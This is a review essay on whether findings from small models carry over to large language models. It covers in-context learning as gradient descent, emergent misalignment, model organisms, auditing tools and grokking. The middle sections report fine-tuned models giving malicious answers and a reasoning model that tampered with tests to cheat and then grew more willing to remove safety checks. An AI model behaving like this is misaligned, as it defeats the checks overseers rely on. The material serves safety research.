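Linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, computes a sum of the same form. It multiplies each token's value (the information the token passes on) by the dot product of its key with the current query, and adds up the results. Suppose each token holds a pair (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ). If the key is *x*ᵢ, the value is *y*ᵢ, the query is *x*, and the layer multiplies the sum by η/*N*, the two predictions are identical. (The original construction produces the prediction with a minus sign, which a later step reverses.)

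For example, suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3, and η is 0.4. Gradient descent gives *w* = 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2 and predicts 6. In the attention layer, the dot products are 3 and 6, so the sum is 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, and multiplying by 0.2 also gives 6.

This construction shows that a transformer can do gradient descent, but not that training leads it to do so. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of new regression problems and compared it with their construction. The two made almost the same predictions, including on inputs outside the training range, where both got worse in the same way. Their weights also matched after a correction for scale, and a layer that averaged the two sets of weights performed just as well.

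The match with gradient descent was looser in more realistic networks. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. Networks with softmax attention agreed less closely than those with linear attention. Von Oswald and colleagues suggested that language models learn in context in a similar way, but expected their findings to explain only a limited part of how they do so.

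The two explanations also overlap. When *x* and *y* arrived as separate tokens, a two-layer network first copied each *y* next to its *x*, much as the earlier head in an induction circuit records the previous token. Von Oswald and colleagues suggested that induction heads could be a special case of gradient descent. Suppose *x*ᵢ is a token, *y*ᵢ is the token that followed it, and every token in the vocabulary has its own dimension. The dot product *x*ᵢ · *x* is then 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, so the sum above picks out whatever followed earlier occurrences of the current token, which is the induction rule. As with the clock and the pizza, whether these count as one mechanism or two depends on how abstract the description is.

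The explanation does not always hold, even in small models. In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) trained more than 30 small transformers, most with ordinary softmax attention, on functions of the form *ax* + *b*. They then tested the models with *a* and *b* drawn from wider distributions than in training. The table gives the average squared error of a 12-layer model and two simple alternatives.

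| Spread of *a* and *b* | Transformer | Average of the three nearest examples | Always answering zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 0.0 | 0.03 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 19.22 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 1.09 | 52.23 |
| 10 | 73.5 | 4.01 | 199.31 |

Gradient descent on a linear model gives predictions proportional to the *y* values, so functions ten times as large should make the squared error 100 times as large. The transformer's error at a spread of 1 rounds to 0.0, so it is below 0.05 and should have risen to at most about 5 if the transformer worked this way. Naim and colleagues found that their models' predictions, unlike a linear model's, stayed within fixed limits, often close to the largest and smallest values seen in training.

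### Objections from pretrained language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) argued in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that the small experiments show that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent on a given task, but not that ordinary pretraining produces such weights. Researchers trained the small models only on sequences of examples followed by a question, all from the kind of task used to test them later. Language models train on ordinary text and learn in context without being trained to do so directly. A difference in training can matter as much as a difference in size, as it did in the chain-of-thought experiments.

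Their second objection is that LLaMA-7B's weight matrices have far fewer entries near zero than those in the construction. The construction's key and query matrices keep *x* and discard *y*, so nearly all their entries are zero. If *x* and *y* each had 4,096 dimensions, the width of LLaMA-7B, only 4,096 of each matrix's 8,192² entries would be nonzero, so more than 99.99% would be zero. The value matrix would be about 75% zeros.

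This objection is weaker than the number makes it look. Von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that only the products of certain matrices have to match the construction. Rotating all the keys and queries together leaves every dot product unchanged but fills in the zeros in half of each matrix. If the network also stores *x* and *y* in a mixture of dimensions, the remaining zeros can disappear too. A fairer test would use a property that these changes don't affect, such as the number of independent directions in the product of the matrices.

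Shen and colleagues also note that the construction multiplies by η/*N*, so its weights would have to change with the number of examples. This is a problem for linear attention, but softmax partly solves it because its attention weights sum to one regardless of the number of examples.

The direct comparisons are more persuasive. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. The two methods differed in accuracy and in which ten tokens the model gave the highest probability. Changing the order of the examples in the prompt changed the outputs less than switching from prompting to fine-tuning did. After fine-tuning on eight examples, the model classified 42% of news stories correctly, and it needed 512 examples to reach 69%. In most of their tests, prompting worked better than fine-tuning on the same few examples. This is strong evidence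 that in-context learning in LLaMA-7B is not equivalent to fine-tuning the model itself.

Dai and colleagues had reported that in-context learning and gradient descent were similar in real language models. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison and added an untrained model as a baseline. One measure compared how the examples changed each attention layer's output with how fine-tuning changed it, and a score of 1 would mean that both changed it in the same direction. On four of five datasets, the untrained model scored at least as high as the trained one, for example 0.09 against 0.05 on film reviews. An untrained model can't learn in context, so a score it can match is no evidence of a learned algorithm. The original measure also rescaled the outputs in a way that let even random changes score 0.25.

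Deutch and colleagues also noted that each layer in a forward pass depends only on earlier layers, whereas fine-tuning adjusts each layer using corrections from later ones. When they changed fine-tuning so that each layer learned separately, the average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low. They point out that this evidence concerns gradient descent on the language model itself. The much simpler model that the small-model explanation places inside the network could still exist.

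### The argument from order

The remaining objection applies to the hidden model too. Ordinary gradient descent on the whole set of examples averages their corrections, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues put the same eight examples into LLaMA-7B's prompt in ten different orders and found that its output probabilities varied considerably. GPT-J and Qwen-7B were also sensitive to order. Equivalent algorithms must respond to reordering in the same way, so in-context learning in these models can't be ordinary gradient descent on the whole set.

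But the construction itself does not predict ordinary gradient descent in such models. In most language models a token can attend only to earlier tokens. Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, worked out what the linear construction does under this restriction. With one layer, the order still makes no difference, because the final question can attend to every example. With more layers, each example's token also carries the error left over from earlier layers, and that error depends only on the examples before it. As layers are added, the result approaches online gradient descent, which processes the examples one at a time:

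new *w* = *w* − (*w* · *x* − *y*) *x* / |*x*|²

Each step is large enough to fit the latest example exactly. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (1, 3), which contradict each other. Then *w* is 2 after the first example and 3 after the second. If the order is reversed, *w* ends at 2. Ordinary gradient descent would settle at 2.5 in either order.

This version of the theory therefore predicts order sensitivity. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), which developed a similar explanation at about the same time, also has a construction that learns from one example at a time. *Batch-ICL* (2024), which defends the theory, likewise compares in-context learning to training on one example per step, where each update depends on the examples before it.

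Shen and colleagues anticipated this reply. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with stochastic gradient descent and Adam, whose results can depend on the order of the examples, and found that in-context learning was still much more sensitive to order. But they trained for up to 200 passes through the eight examples and took measurements every 20 passes, whereas the online construction uses each example once.

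The effect of order depends heavily on the number of passes. In the example above, a single pass with full steps gives 2 or 3 depending on the order, a gap of 1. With steps a tenth as large and many passes, *w* ends each pass at about 2.53 in one order and 2.47 in the other, a gap of about 0.05. Shen and colleagues also found that order mattered less as fine-tuning went on. Their test therefore counts against repeated fine-tuning but is only weak evidence about a single pass of online learning. A more direct test would check whether the latest examples influence a language model as strongly as the online formula predicts.

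Some evidence from larger models fits the online version. Ding and colleagues trained pairs of T5 language models that differed in whether the examples in a prompt could attend to one another in both directions. The theory predicts that models with this two-way attention learn better from examples. On a broad set of exam questions, they scored 28.8% against 28.0% for the models without it at the smallest size, and 39.5% against 30.5% at the largest. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) found that models with two-way attention were also less sensitive to the order of the examples. These results support the theory only weakly, because two-way attention could help for many reasons unrelated to gradient descent.

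### Newer versions of the explanation

Work since 2025 has removed some of the original simplifications. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, replaced linear attention with softmax and regression with classification, which is closer to predicting the next token. They showed that a softmax layer can take a step of kernel gradient descent, a version in which examples close to the question count for more. If all inputs have the same length, the contribution of example *i* is proportional to

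exp(−|*x*ᵢ − *x*|² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly the influence fades with distance. One-layer models trained on problems with five classes and 100 examples mostly learned this method, including a suitable σ. A few did something else: they attended to the most distant examples and ruled out their labels. The step can also be described as a weighted vote among nearby examples, without mentioning gradient descent. The models had again trained only on problems of this kind, and Dragutinović and colleagues leave networks with several layers and MLP blocks to future work.

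Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, have a result that covers much more realistic transformers. They show that the effect of a prompt on a transformer block is exactly the same as a change to the weights of its MLP. Let *W* be the first weight matrix of the MLP, *a* the attention layer's output without the context, and *a* + *d* its output with the context. The equivalent change is

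Δ*W* = (*Wd*) *a*ᵀ / |*a*|²

because (*W* + Δ*W*) *a* = *W*(*a* + *d*). For example, if *W* = 3, *a* = 2 and *d* = 3, then Δ*W* = 4.5, and both sides equal 15. (This is the simplest case. Blocks with extra connections need a second correction.) As a model processes a prompt one token at a time, these changes form a sequence that can be written as steps of gradient descent.

The equation holds for any prompt and any weights, even those of an untrained network, and Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that any sequence of weight changes can be written as gradient descent on a suitably chosen loss. The match is therefore certain whether or not the model has learned such an algorithm, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it does not confirm the explanation in real language models. An informative test would check whether the loss corresponds to the task in the prompt. Dherin and colleagues show that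 it does for linear attention with specially chosen weights, and their experiments use models that learn linear functions. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extended the equation to more kinds of transformer block, but listed models trained on language as future work.

The claim that small linear transformers trained on regression learn by gradient descent still holds as a description of their mechanism. For pretrained language models, the evidence supports only the claim that the architecture can implement gradient descent, not the stronger claim that prompting is equivalent to fine-tuning. Language models may still contain a hidden model that learns online. To establish this, researchers would have to find the hidden model's weights inside a language model, change them, and check that the answers shift as the online formula predicts.

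## Small models fine-tuned to show a behaviour

Researchers who trained small transformers on regression problems chose the task but not how the networks would solve it, so the networks could still work in an unexpected way. Model organisms often leave less room for surprise. For example, a researcher who wants a model with false beliefs about baking can write documents that state those beliefs, fine-tune an ordinary language model on them, and check that the model repeats the beliefs. It almost certainly will, whether or not false beliefs arise in a similar way in other models. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and the behaviour is no evidence about how false beliefs would arise in a model that nobody had trained to have them.

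Such a model can still be useful for testing tools that look for hidden behaviour, because the researcher knows what the tools should find. Whether the test results carry over to other models depends on how fine-tuning stored the behaviour and what else it changed in the model.

Emergent misalignment is a more informative case. Researchers fine-tune a model on narrow harmful data and then look for broad harmful behaviour that the data do not contain. The training doesn't guarantee this behaviour, so finding it in a small model too is some evidence that the phenomenon is the same as in large models.

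### From GPT-4o to half a billion parameters

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, while a copy trained on secure code did not. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate of malicious answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

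Turner and colleagues soon reproduced the effect in open models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, using harmful medical, financial and sports advice instead of insecure code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, say the new datasets were a response to the incoherent answers that models trained on insecure code had often given. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, report that Turner's 14-billion-parameter models could give 40% misaligned answers while staying 99% coherent. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the same kinds of advice and asked it 168 questions on other topics.

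| Model | Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% on selected questions, 6% on questions chosen in advance |
| Open models, 14 billion parameters | Harmful advice | Up to 40% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Harmful medical, financial or sports advice | 27%, 35% and 27% |

These figures do not show that small models are more susceptible, because the studies used different graders and the choice of questions alone changed GPT-4o's rate by a factor of three. The fine-tuning data also affects the rate. When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance, it became more misaligned than it did when fine-tuned on insecure code.

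Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and twelve open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. Each model completed 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and a judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one, since any fine-tuning can damage a model somewhat.

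GPT-4o showed the effect, with a gap of 2.4 points. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it with both random seeds, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it with one seed, and no model below 30 billion parameters showed it. The gap correlated with model size (*r* = 0.67), although a few very large models account for most of the correlation. The runs lasted only about 40 steps. The effect appeared only after step 28 in one model with 70 billion parameters and after step 32 in one with 30 billion, so longer runs might have produced it in more of the small models.

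All twelve models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested became misaligned when fine-tuned on reckless medical advice. This may be partly because the medical advice and the test sentences both concern harm to people. Insecure code, which produced the original effect in GPT-4o, has little or no effect on the small models, so they share GPT-4o's symptom but do not clearly share its trigger.

The order of events also depends on the data. Affected models trained on insecure code had learned 93% of their task on average before misalignment became significant, compared with 39% for those trained on medical advice. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that misalignment mostly increased as the training loss fell in a 32-billion-parameter model trained on risky financial advice. Using advice instead of code to produce misalignment in a small model therefore also changes when it appears relative to task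 learning.

Answer format makes the rates even harder to compare. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either insecure code or false answers to trivia questions. The models trained on code often answered unrelated questions with code, which a grader looking for malice will usually rate as harmless. Zhang and colleagues asked their models the original questions in several formats, and the plain version almost always drew the most misaligned answers.

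### Directions, personas and attention heads

The internal evidence comes from different models and methods. Soligo and colleagues studied small open models like Turner's. They averaged a model's activations (its internal values as it processes text) over misaligned answers and subtracted the average over aligned ones. Researchers can add the resulting direction to the activations as a steering vector or remove it from them.

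Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for directions in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large set, here 2.1 million. They took the 1,000 features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning and added each one to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misalignment. The feature with the strongest effect is normally active on speech by morally dubious characters, so they named it the toxic persona. They suggest that GPT-4o learns many characters during pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens those who would plausibly give it, along with their other habits.

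Haseeb and Tahir looked for attention heads instead. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-3B on each kind of advice. For each copy, they moved one head's output at a time into the original model and measured how far this pushed the activations in the misaligned direction.

| Evidence | Models | What the misaligned models share | Effect of an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Small open models | One direction that works across training sets | Adding it causes misalignment; removing it reduces misalignment |
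| Features | GPT-4o | Greater activity in the toxic persona feature | Adding it causes misalignment; subtracting it suppresses misalignment |
| Heads | Three versions of one 3-billion-parameter model | Three of the five highest-ranked heads | Restoring the original output of all five heads reduces misalignment |

The similarity between the first two rows is only moderate evidence of a shared mechanism. Every language model learns from text that contains villains, so any of them may have a direction that makes it talk like one, whatever fine-tuning does to it. A better test, which none of this work includes, would be to run the same documents through a small model and GPT-4o and check whether the small model's direction also responds to dubious characters.

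The three copies share three heads, far too many to be chance, since lists of five heads drawn at random from the 368 candidates would have about 0.001 in common on average. Restoring the original outputs of each copy's five heads cut misaligned answers from 39% to 23% in the medical copy, from 51% to 13% in the financial copy and from 42% to 11% in the sports copy. Restoring the outputs of random heads from the same layers left the rates at 34%, 55% and 43%. Haseeb and Tahir also moved the three shared heads' outputs between copies, which recovered 59–119% of the heads' usual effect on which of two prepared answers a copy preferred.

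These results come from nine prompts and one training run per dataset. The copies also started from the same weights, which makes them more likely to use the same heads than two models of different sizes would be. The experiment therefore supports a shared mechanism across training data but does not test whether models of different sizes share it.

A rival explanation is that harmful fine-tuning partly undoes safety training, and the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with their pretrained versions, question by question, and found correlations of about 0.3. That fits the explanation but leaves most of the variation unaccounted for. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became just as broadly misaligned after harmful fine-tuning, which is evidence against this as a full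 explanation.

The toxic persona feature also helped the team recognize a look-alike. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, misaligned answers appeared within five to ten steps, even if the human answers were harmless. But the more incoherent these models were, the more misaligned they seemed, and the toxic persona feature was hardly active. The team concluded that this was probably a different effect, in which some incoherent answers happen to be nasty. A small model whose misalignment grows with its incoherence may be showing this other effect, so the high coherence of Turner's 14-billion-parameter models is an important part of their match to large models.

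### Remedies tried at several sizes

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reversed the misalignment of GPT-4o with very little further training. The share of misaligned answers fell to 0.1% after training on 120 examples of secure code, and to 0.5% when 120 correct health answers were used instead.

Vaugrante and colleagues tried this remedy on all three sizes of GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned each model first on 800 false trivia answers and then on the correct answers to the same questions. To measure harmfulness, they asked provocative questions, kept the worst of ten answers to each, and scored it from 0 to 1. The original models averaged 0.07. Training on false answers raised the score to 0.80 in the full model, 0.60 in mini and 0.73 in nano. Training on correct answers then lowered the full model's score to 0.18, but the reported averages imply that the two smaller models still scored about 0.56.

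The remedy therefore worked much better in the large model, and a team that had tried it only on the small ones might have abandoned it. Part of the difference may come from the settings, since nano's learning-rate multiplier was a twentieth of the others'. Mini had the same multiplier as the full model, so its poor recovery is harder to attribute to the settings.

Schreiber and Goldstein proposed stopping fine-tuning early to avoid emergent misalignment. Seven of their runs on insecure code produced misalignment, in models from 30 to 671 billion parameters. In five of these, they could stop before it appeared and keep at least 90% of the coding skill. They could never do this with medical advice, because misalignment appeared too early. Success depended more on the data than on model size. A team that studied early stopping in a small model trained on bad medical advice would have wrongly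 concluded that the method could not help a large model trained on insecure code.

OpenAI does not give customers checkpoints from partway through fine-tuning, so for GPT-4o Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of the coding skill. This is the closest these studies come to applying a remedy found in one model to another, but most of the runs that suggested the remedy used models larger than GPT-4o, which has an estimated 200 billion parameters. None of the studies found a remedy in a small model and then tried it for the first time in a large one.

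### What else the training changes

Fine-tuning that installs a behaviour can also damage the rest of the model. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) compare two 1-billion-parameter models that researchers had trained to believe false facts about baking cakes. Both showed the behaviour 71% of the time, but in ordinary chat one answered normally and the other kept repeating itself. Because the behaviour rate did not reveal this difference, Wang, Bau and Wallace propose several other ways to compare a model organism with the model it came from.

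| What they check | How they measure it |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | How often it appears on prompts that should trigger it, and on similar prompts without the trigger |
| Knowledge | Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects |
| Chat | Score on MT-Bench, a set of graded conversations |
| Natural reasoning | How often a judge can tell its worked maths solutions from the original model's (ideally 50%, which is guessing) |
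| Natural activations | How many of the words decoded from its changed activations on unrelated web text point to the planted behaviour (ideally none) |

The last check matters because narrow training can leave a trace of its subject in a model's activations, even on unrelated text. A tool that finds this trace may seem to detect the behaviour but miss it in a model that acquired it differently.

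The team then tested whether these scores predict what interpretability tools recover. The logit lens, one such tool, applies a model's output layer to its intermediate activations to show which words they make most likely. In 19 models with planted quirks, the logit lens revealed more about the quirk when the model had kept more of its knowledge (correlation 0.76), chat quality (0.61) and natural reasoning (0.58), so damage to the model apparently made the quirk harder to detect.

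This did not hold everywhere. Wang, Bau and Wallace also trained medical models with a bias about patients' race, sex or age. They examined these models with the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes between layers. The lens revealed more of the racial bias in models that had kept more medical knowledge (correlation 0.49), but less of the bias about sex in models that were better at chat (−0.40). All of these results are correlations, and the training method could affect both the damage and the readout. Because the sign differs between biases, a researcher can't correct a tool's score for damage by a fixed amount, so it is safer to reduce the damage itself.

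They found two ways to do so. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers did less harm than training a model to imitate answers. They could also blend the trained weights with the original ones:

new weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × trained weights

In one model with an age bias, lowering *q* from 1 to 0.8 left the behaviour rate almost unchanged, but at 0.6 the rate was below the study's threshold. Across the range, lower values of *q* restored medical accuracy and natural reasoning. Mixing ordinary chat into the training data, a common precaution, made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the models picked up the style of the chat data.

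### One behaviour, seven training methods

The cake models come from a larger experiment in *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), which planted three harmless quirks in models with about 1 billion parameters: false facts about cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. The experiment used seven training methods. Six added the quirk to a finished model through imitation of conversations, imitation of documents or preference pairs, each with and without unrelated data. The seventh included the quirk in the preference training that the original developers had used. The ICML conference abstract covered 54 models, and the later version covers 61, plus 96 more that learned a quirk by imitating another model.

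For each quirk, the team adjusted training until nearly all the models showed it at about the same rate. They then tried several tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. How well the tools worked still varied widely with the training method, and the ranking of methods changed between quirks and between model families. Repeating the training with the data in a different order made little difference, so luck in a single run could not fully explain the variation.

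The more realistic seventh method usually produced models among the hardest to read. Models that had learned by imitating a teacher model were also harder to read than most. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 16% of cases for these students, compared with 41% for models trained directly. The team chose teachers and students from different model families to avoid subliminal learning. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data have an unnatural style, which leaves a trace that tools can detect. Students are trained on their teacher's ordinary-looking answers instead.

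Mixing in unrelated data is supposed to hide a quirk. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two, made it easier to find in two, and made no real difference in four. A tool's success on one model organism may therefore depend as much on the training recipe as on the tool. The experiment used only very small models and harmless quirks, and nobody has shown that the variation is as large in bigger models or for behaviour such as deception.

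Szablewski's team had also checked samples from the models for basic coherence, and all but one student model passed. Such a check can evidently miss a model that breaks down in ordinary chat.

### The dispute over "fried" model organisms

*Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a 2026 paper by the research group Arcadia Alignment, reported broader damage in fine-tuned models. The group tested three published collections: models with exaggerated characters, models with hidden behaviours from a set called AuditBench, and emergently misaligned models. Almost all chose between outcomes much less consistently than the models they came from, and the emergently misaligned ones were worse at every size tested. Many also followed instructions less well and predicted web text less accurately, even when their exam scores had held up.

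Some AuditBench models were trained on documents about a fictional AI system called PRISM-4 and repeated this material without prompting. Of 18,584 completions, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. In a sample of 300 of these, 41% had nothing to do with the prompt, which extrapolates to about 6% of all completions.

Several researchers replied to the post. One who had worked on AuditBench explained that the Qwen versions handled their reasoning badly because the builders had deliberately trained them in a format without reasoning. The main AuditBench results used Llama models. Another researcher thought the loss of consistent preferences might be real but found most of the other evidence weak. They argued that predicting web text is a poor test of a chat model, that the drops in exam scores were mostly small, and that a model trained to be poetic or flattering should be expected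 to follow precise instructions less well.

These replies rebut much of the argument for general damage, but not the concern about leaked training material. The critic accepted that the planted quirks were too conspicuous for testing auditing tools, but argued that this does not matter for research on emergent misalignment. Another group replied that it had found similar leaks in many public model organisms. Its method ranks a model's completions by how much less likely they are under a trusted reference model, and the planted behaviour often appears in the top ten or hundred completions.

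### Severe cases and natural cases

Much of this disagreement comes from different purposes. Arcadia Alignment separates testing a remedy, which calls for a severe case, from learning how a behaviour arises, which calls for a natural one. *Three types of model organism* makes a similar distinction between worst-case models, which need not be realistic, and models built to resemble the real situation, which need not be difficult.

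| Criterion | Severe case, for testing a remedy | Natural case, for learning how the behaviour arises |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Any method that makes the remedy's job hard | A method that developers might plausibly use |
| Strength of the behaviour | High, if that makes the remedy's job harder | Whatever the training produces, even if it is rare |
| Other abilities | Good enough that damage does not help the remedy | Close to those of an ordinary model |
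| Main evidence | Other remedies fail on it | The behaviour appears without examples of it in the data |

A severe case is useful because a remedy that works on it should also work on milder ones, but this only follows if the case is severe in the respect that the remedy has to overcome. An auditing tool can easily detect a behaviour that shows up constantly and leaks into unrelated answers. By that standard, many standard model organisms are mild cases, and the students in the quirk experiment are a better test. A severe case for retraining is one that resists it. GPT-4o's emergent misalignment disappeared after 120 examples, so a high rate of misaligned answers does not make a model a hard test of retraining. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* describes a project that built deceptive models to test detection methods, and concludes that the models were too simple for the results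 to transfer to more capable AI.

By the last criterion in the table, emergent misalignment is a better natural case than a planted quirk, but its training data are far from natural. Usually a language model writes them to order, and every answer is bad. When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI mixed good and bad answers, broad misalignment appeared only once bad answers made up 25% of the data for health advice and 75% for code.

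In another, more realistic experiment, a reasoning model learned during reinforcement learning to cheat on programming tasks by tampering with the tests. It gave no misaligned answers on the main set of questions, but it became more willing to remove safety checks and to state answers confidently when it lacked the tools to find them. A researcher who had studied only small models trained on bad advice would have looked for misaligned answers rather than these changes.

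A model organism can serve both purposes if its training is realistic and its behaviour is hard for the remedy to fix. The quirks that Szablewski's team built into the developers' own preference training come closest, but this method takes far more computing power than imitation and requires training data that most developers do not publish.

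## Tuning a small setting until the effect appears

Szablewski's team could safely tune its model organisms until the quirks appeared, because it only wanted known quirks to test tools on. Such tuning is a problem if the small model is meant as evidence about a large one. Researchers who keep changing a small setting until an effect appears will often succeed, and readers who see only the final setting can't tell how long the search took.

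### Forking paths

Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that researchers face a version of this problem even if they run only one analysis. One of their examples is a study that reported that women were more likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility. The researchers said they had set out to test that one hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken accepted this. But a difference in red alone, in pink alone, or only among the students in the sample would have fit the theory just as well. The study counted days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile and compared them with all other days, while a similar study in the same journal compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest.

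If the data had looked different, another analysis would have seemed just as natural. The risk of a false result therefore depends on every analysis the researchers would have accepted (the "forking paths"), including those they never ran.

Anyone who builds a small reproduction must choose the model's size, its data, the learning rate, the scale of the initial weights, the length of training, the metric, the threshold at which the effect counts as present, and the random seed. With three reasonable options for each, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 versions of the experiment. The choice of metric alone can produce a jump, and the learning rate can determine which kind of loss spike a model has. The choice of test questions strongly affected how misaligned GPT-4o appeared.

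### Flukes and look-alikes

A search can go wrong by finding a fluke, an effect that appeared by chance. Suppose a team tries 20 independent settings, and each has a 5% chance of showing the effect through luck alone. The probability of at least one success is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Running more seeds solves this problem. If the team reruns the successful setting with five new seeds, the probability that the effect appears by luck in at least four of them is about 1 in 33,000. The original run doesn't count, because the team selected it for its success.

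A search can also find a look-alike, which is a real and repeatable effect that the tuned setting causes by a mechanism absent from the large model. For example, a small model may diverge because its learning rate is far too high, while the large run diverged because of noisy data. If the look-alike appears in 95% of runs, it will appear with all five new seeds with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%. A small model with the right mechanism and the same success rate would also pass 77% of the time, so the extra seeds can show that the effect is reliable but not that it has the same cause as in the large model.

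Trying many settings makes it more likely that a small model will match the large one through a different mechanism. Suppose that in a setting chosen beforehand, the small model would match with probability 0.8 if the mechanism is the same and 0.1 if it is different (these numbers are invented). A match then multiplies the odds of a shared mechanism by 8. But if the team can try 20 independent settings and stop at the first match, a different mechanism will produce one with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A shared mechanism will almost certainly produce one too, so a match now multiplies the odds by only about 1.1. A researcher who initially gave a shared mechanism a 20% chance should raise that to only 22% after the search, compared with 67% if the setting had been chosen beforehand.

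### Inducing grokking

Researchers can produce grokking by tuning, although it was first discovered in small models rather than large ones. A network groks when its test accuracy rises long after its training accuracy has become nearly perfect. Power and colleagues first reported this in 2022 in a two-layer transformer trained on small sets of arithmetic problems. Researchers have since induced it in many settings where it does not normally occur.

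Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, film reviews and molecules by cutting the training data and enlarging the initial weights. None of these networks grokked with standard initial weights. They used squared error as the loss on handwritten digits, but *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that grokking on the same digits needed a much more extreme setting with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also produced grokking in linear regression.

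| Task | Training data | Initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, squared error | 1,000 of 60,000 images | Enlarged |
| Handwritten digits, cross-entropy | 200 images in total | 100 times the standard size |
| Film reviews | 1,000 of 50,000 reviews | 6 times the standard size |
| Molecules | 200 molecules | 3 times the standard size |
| Linear regression | 2 points | 0.0005 on the useful input, 0.9 on each of three useless ones |

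Liu and colleagues explain the delay by the overall size of the weights. When the weights are large, many solutions fit the training data, but few of them work on new data. A network that starts there quickly memorizes its examples and then has almost no gradient left to follow. Weight decay slowly shrinks the weights until they reach the size *w*\* at which networks generalize well. If the weights start at size *w*₀ and the decay rate is γ, this takes a time of roughly

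*t* ≈ ln(*w*₀/*w*\*) / γ

Weights that start at twice the right size take about 7 units of time to shrink to it with a decay rate of 0.1, and about 23 units with 0.03. In a small test network, the time to memorize did not depend on weight decay, while the time to generalize was inversely proportional to it, as the formula predicts. A researcher can therefore make the delay almost as long as desired by lowering the weight decay.

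Miller and colleagues found another way to lengthen the delay and called it concealment. They added 10 to 40 random bits to each input in six arithmetic tasks, so the network had to learn which bits to ignore. The delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of added bits.

These effects are repeatable, so they are not flukes. Whether they are the same phenomenon or only resemble it depends on the level of description. Liu and colleagues admit that enlarging the weights "seems a bit artificial" and does not explain why arithmetic tasks show grokking with standard weights. They suggest that a network memorizing sums starts with a poor internal representation of the numbers, and that its weights suit this representation but are too large once a better one is available. On this account, both kinds of network have oversized weights, but the researchers enlarged them in the digit experiment,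 whereas in arithmetic they become oversized because of what the network has to learn. The digit experiment therefore explains little about why arithmetic produces grokking.

### The argument about edge cases

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that much research of this kind explains effects that hardly occur in practice. They call grokking and two other well-known phenomena edge cases. In their view, edge cases are useful only for testing broad theories about how networks learn and don't need their own explanations, because nobody who trains real models has to deal with them.

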